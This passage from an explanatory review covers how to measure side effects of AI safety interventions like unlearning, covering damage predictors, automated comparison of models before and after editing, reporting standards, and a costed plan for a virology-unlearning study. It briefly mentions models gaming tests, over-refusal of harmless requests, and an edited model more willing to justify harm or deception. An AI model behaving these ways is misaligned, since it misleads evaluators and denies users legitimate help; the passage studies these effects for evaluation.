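A ratio of 0 means no damage to the test set, and a ratio of 1 means as much damage to the test set as to the forget set. The Llama averages above correspond to ratios of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

The predictor uses 80 features of the two sets of text, such as their length and variety. The most informative was how far apart the two sets are in meaning. Su and colleagues fitted three types of statistical model to results from nine topics and tested them on the tenth. They report accuracy as *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

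The best of the three types reached an *R*² between 0.58 and 0.89 on the tenth topic, depending on the language model and unlearning method. But someone using the predictor would have to choose a type before seeing those results. Su and colleagues print all the scores, so it is possible to work out what would have happened if they had chosen the type that did best in cross-validation on the first nine topics:

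| Language model and unlearning method | Best *R*² on the tenth topic | *R*² of the type chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The six predictions are still useful, but four are only moderately accurate, and the set covers just one new topic. The evidence on ranking is harder to interpret. For UNDIAL on Llama, the paper reports a rank correlation between predicted and actual damage of 0.86 or more in one place and 0.59 in another, apparently for the same kind of test.

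Building the predictor also takes about 90 completed unlearning runs on the same model with the same method, so a team with a single unlearning task would save no work by using it. Such a team could use distance in meaning alone, which requires no unlearning runs. On Llama, simple measures based on this distance had rank correlations with actual damage of 0.35 to 0.60, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for the full predictor.

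Su and colleagues didn't test RMU, and a predictor based mostly on topic and style might well miss the kind of damage RMU did on questions containing the word "Challenger". A developer can also use predictions to avoid unwelcome results by testing only where little damage is predicted. A plan should therefore commit the team to testing the areas with the highest predicted damage.

### Searching for changes nobody predicted

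Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a system that compares a model before and after an intervention without a list of expected changes:

1. Both versions answer the same prompts, sorted into groups by subject.
2. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and describes how the two versions differ.
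3. A second language model reads this description and a series of new answers. Without knowing which version wrote each answer, it scores how well the answer fits the description of each.
4. The system keeps the description only if these scores distinguish the two versions better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions.

The measure of success is the *AUC*, the probability that the scores correctly order a random pair of answers, one from each version. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

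To check that the system works, Pope and colleagues instructed a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas and searched four times per persona for the difference this made. Every search found the persona, even though they counted only prompts on other subjects. But these changes were large, with an average AUC of 0.94, so the check provides little evidence about whether the system can detect subtle damage.

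They then applied the system to three real interventions. The table gives the average number of differences that passed the test:

| Intervention | Statements about values and personality (135 groups) | Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia (50 groups) | Questions about misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reasoning model's answers | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
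| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The fact-editing experiment is the best argument for open-ended search. A conventional test comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers to the personality statements found almost no change. But in longer answers, the edited model kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and often described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, so spillover from the edits is a plausible explanation. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception, an unexpected result of editing ten facts.

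The model that had unlearned Harry Potter showed no validated differences on values and personality. When asked to finish sentences, it more often left blanks, repeated the prompt or gave people the wrong role, though these differences were mild (highest AUC 0.644). A search that used only the personality statements would have missed them, so the choice of prompts matters, much as the choice of retain set does elsewhere.

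The zero doesn't rule out serious damage either. In the unlearning comparison, the second language model judged 400 answers for each description. By the paper's own approximation, a lone difference among 135 descriptions would need an AUC of about 0.60 to pass. Suppose that the altered model writes gibberish in a share *x* of its answers and is otherwise unchanged. Even a judge that recognised all the gibberish would get only

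AUC = 0.5 + *x* ÷ 2

To reach 0.60, the model would have to write gibberish in 20% of its answers. If it wrote gibberish in 10% of one group's answers, the search would usually miss it, but a person who read 50 answers from that group would almost certainly notice. Pope and colleagues also limited answers to 112 tokens (words or parts of words), so the search can't detect a breakdown later in a long answer.

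A description can pass without being correct in every detail, because it only has to help identify which version wrote an answer. Pope and colleagues suggest using the results to choose more targeted tests. That seems right, since the search can provide evidence that a model has become less factual but doesn't measure how much knowledge it has lost.

Finding and checking a description cost about $0.09 on average, so searching all 200 groups would cost about $18, plus the cost of running the two versions. Outsiders can also run this search if they can send prompts to both versions. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a similar method, which needs only the models' answers, with one that analyses those answers using the internal features of a separate model. As the title indicates, the simpler method was competitive.

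### What reporting standards ask for

There seems to be no reporting standard specifically for the side effects of safety interventions. STREAM covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *Evaluation Cards*, the project that collected more than 100,000 published results, also proposes a standard record for AI tests in general. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers studies that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. All three contain requirements that a side-effect report could borrow:

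| Source | Useful requirements |
|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | State what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance. Give the uncertainty, the number of runs and any results under other test conditions. |
| *Evaluation Cards* | Cover preregistration, held-back questions, and signs that a model has seen or gamed the test. |
| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | Register the plan and one primary outcome, and report deviations. If a metric changes during the study, report the original analysis too. Report all harms in each group, including those that aren't statistically significant. |

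STREAM's requirement to state what evidence would have changed the conclusion would be especially useful. Researchers reporting an unlearning method would have to say, for example, that they would no longer claim to have preserved general abilities if the model's mathematics score fell by more than 3 points. For full credit, a developer must also report whether it registered these conditions, but read literally, this requirement can be met by answering "no".

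Some of STREAM's other advice would be harmful in a side-effect evaluation. STREAM encourages developers to get the best possible performance from a model, for example with better prompts and repeated attempts, because the worst mistake in a weapons test is to underestimate what the model can do. Doing the same with an altered model can hide a loss, and overlooking a loss is the worst mistake in a side-effect test. TAR's scores, for example, depended heavily on the prompt format. A side-effect report should therefore give results for ordinary prompts and for the worst format tried.

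The trial guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. For side effects, such a strict threshold would make real harms easier to miss, as correcting for many tests does, though the requirement to report all harms partly makes up for this.

There is very little evidence that developers follow any of these documents. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, and found that each included useful details that the others lacked. But those reports appeared in spring 2025, before STREAM, so they provide only a baseline. The trial guidelines have not been piloted, and their authors acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following them improves research.

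*Evaluation Cards* collects most of its information automatically from public sources instead of relying on developers to fill in forms. None of its 635 benchmarks had a link to a preregistration, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the requested information. These figures probably understate how much researchers document, because only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching record from the project's main source of background information. The system sets no pass mark, so a developer who leaves fields blank faces no penalty except that readers can see what is missing.

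### A worked plan for one unlearning study

Suppose a team wants to remove knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous from an open model with 8 billion parameters. The plan below combines methods from the studies above, but nobody has tested it as a whole, and its margins are invented for illustration. In a real study, before running any tests, the team would ask virologists, doctors and other users how much loss they could accept.

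| What the team measures | Test | Questions | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virology | New questions, half of them secret | 2,750 | 2 points |
| Nearby subjects, such as immunology | New questions | 1,250 | 3 points |
| Lookalikes and mixed prompts | Harmless questions that resemble a forgotten question or follow one in the same prompt | 1,250 | 3 points |
| General knowledge | MMLU, including every subject score | 14,042 | 1 point |
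| Written reasoning | GSM8K | 1,319 | 3 points |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that look dangerous, half of them about biology | 1,250 | 3 points |
| Safety outside biology | Harmful requests from the two benchmarks that Qi and colleagues used | 780 | 4 points |

The first two rows are graded neighbours, and MMLU covers more distant knowledge. Within each grade, the team would include the subjects closest in meaning to the forget set, since unlearning is most likely to damage the model's knowledge of those. It would write the answers to the virology questions in advance but have the model answer in its own words, so that the test can detect unreadable output. An independent group of biologists would write the secret questions and test the released model on them once.

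The number of questions comes from Singh's formula, adjusted for a 95% interval. With 14% flips and a 2-point margin, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.14 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,750 questions. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of passing if the intervention did no damage. The chance that all seven tests would pass is only about 21% if they are independent, so the team should make a separate claim for each test instead of claiming that everything stayed the same.

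Before testing the real models, the team would run the same tests on a deliberately damaged model and replace any test that should have detected the damage but didn't.

They would choose λ in pilot runs on separate questions, and later publish every setting they tried with its scores. Then they would train five final models with different random seeds and release the first, whatever its results. The margins would apply to that model. The other four would show how much the side effects vary between training runs.

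The team would also look for changes it hadn't predicted. It would run an automated comparison like that of Pope and colleagues, with biology prompts added, and two people would each read the same 500 randomly chosen answers. If they found no serious failures, the team could use the rule of three to estimate that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.6%. The team would commit in advance to reporting any serious damage in the abstract, even if the model passes all seven planned tests.

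The paper's main table would include every test and every training run, with the scores before and after unlearning, the number of flips in each direction, the interval and the margin. It would mark any test that wasn't in the plan. The table should not average general retention with retention close to the target. Feng and colleagues distinguish the two because they expect over-unlearning to be most likely close to the target.

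A separate list would give each deviation, its date, the reason for it and what the team knew at the time. One entry might read: "We removed 40 immunology questions on 3 March because their answer keys were wrong. We had not yet tested any unlearned model on them." A reader could then judge whether the results might have influenced the change.

Most of the cost would be for people's time. The plan needs 5,875 new questions. If a language model drafts them and an expert spends two minutes checking each one, the checking would take about 196 hours and cost $11,750 at an assumed $60 an hour. Reading the 500 answers twice, at a minute per reading, would add about $1,000.

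Computing would be much cheaper. The unaltered model, the five unlearned models and the deliberately damaged one would answer about 158,000 questions in total. Su and colleagues ran each unlearning on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. If the final training and testing took 100 hours on one at $3 an hour, they would cost $300, and the automated comparison would add about $18. The whole evaluation would cost roughly $13,000, not counting the pilot runs or the independent group's fee.

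The hours and hourly rates are guesses, but checking questions would probably still be the largest expense. A team with less money could cut the virology test to 440 questions, which would support only a 5-point margin.
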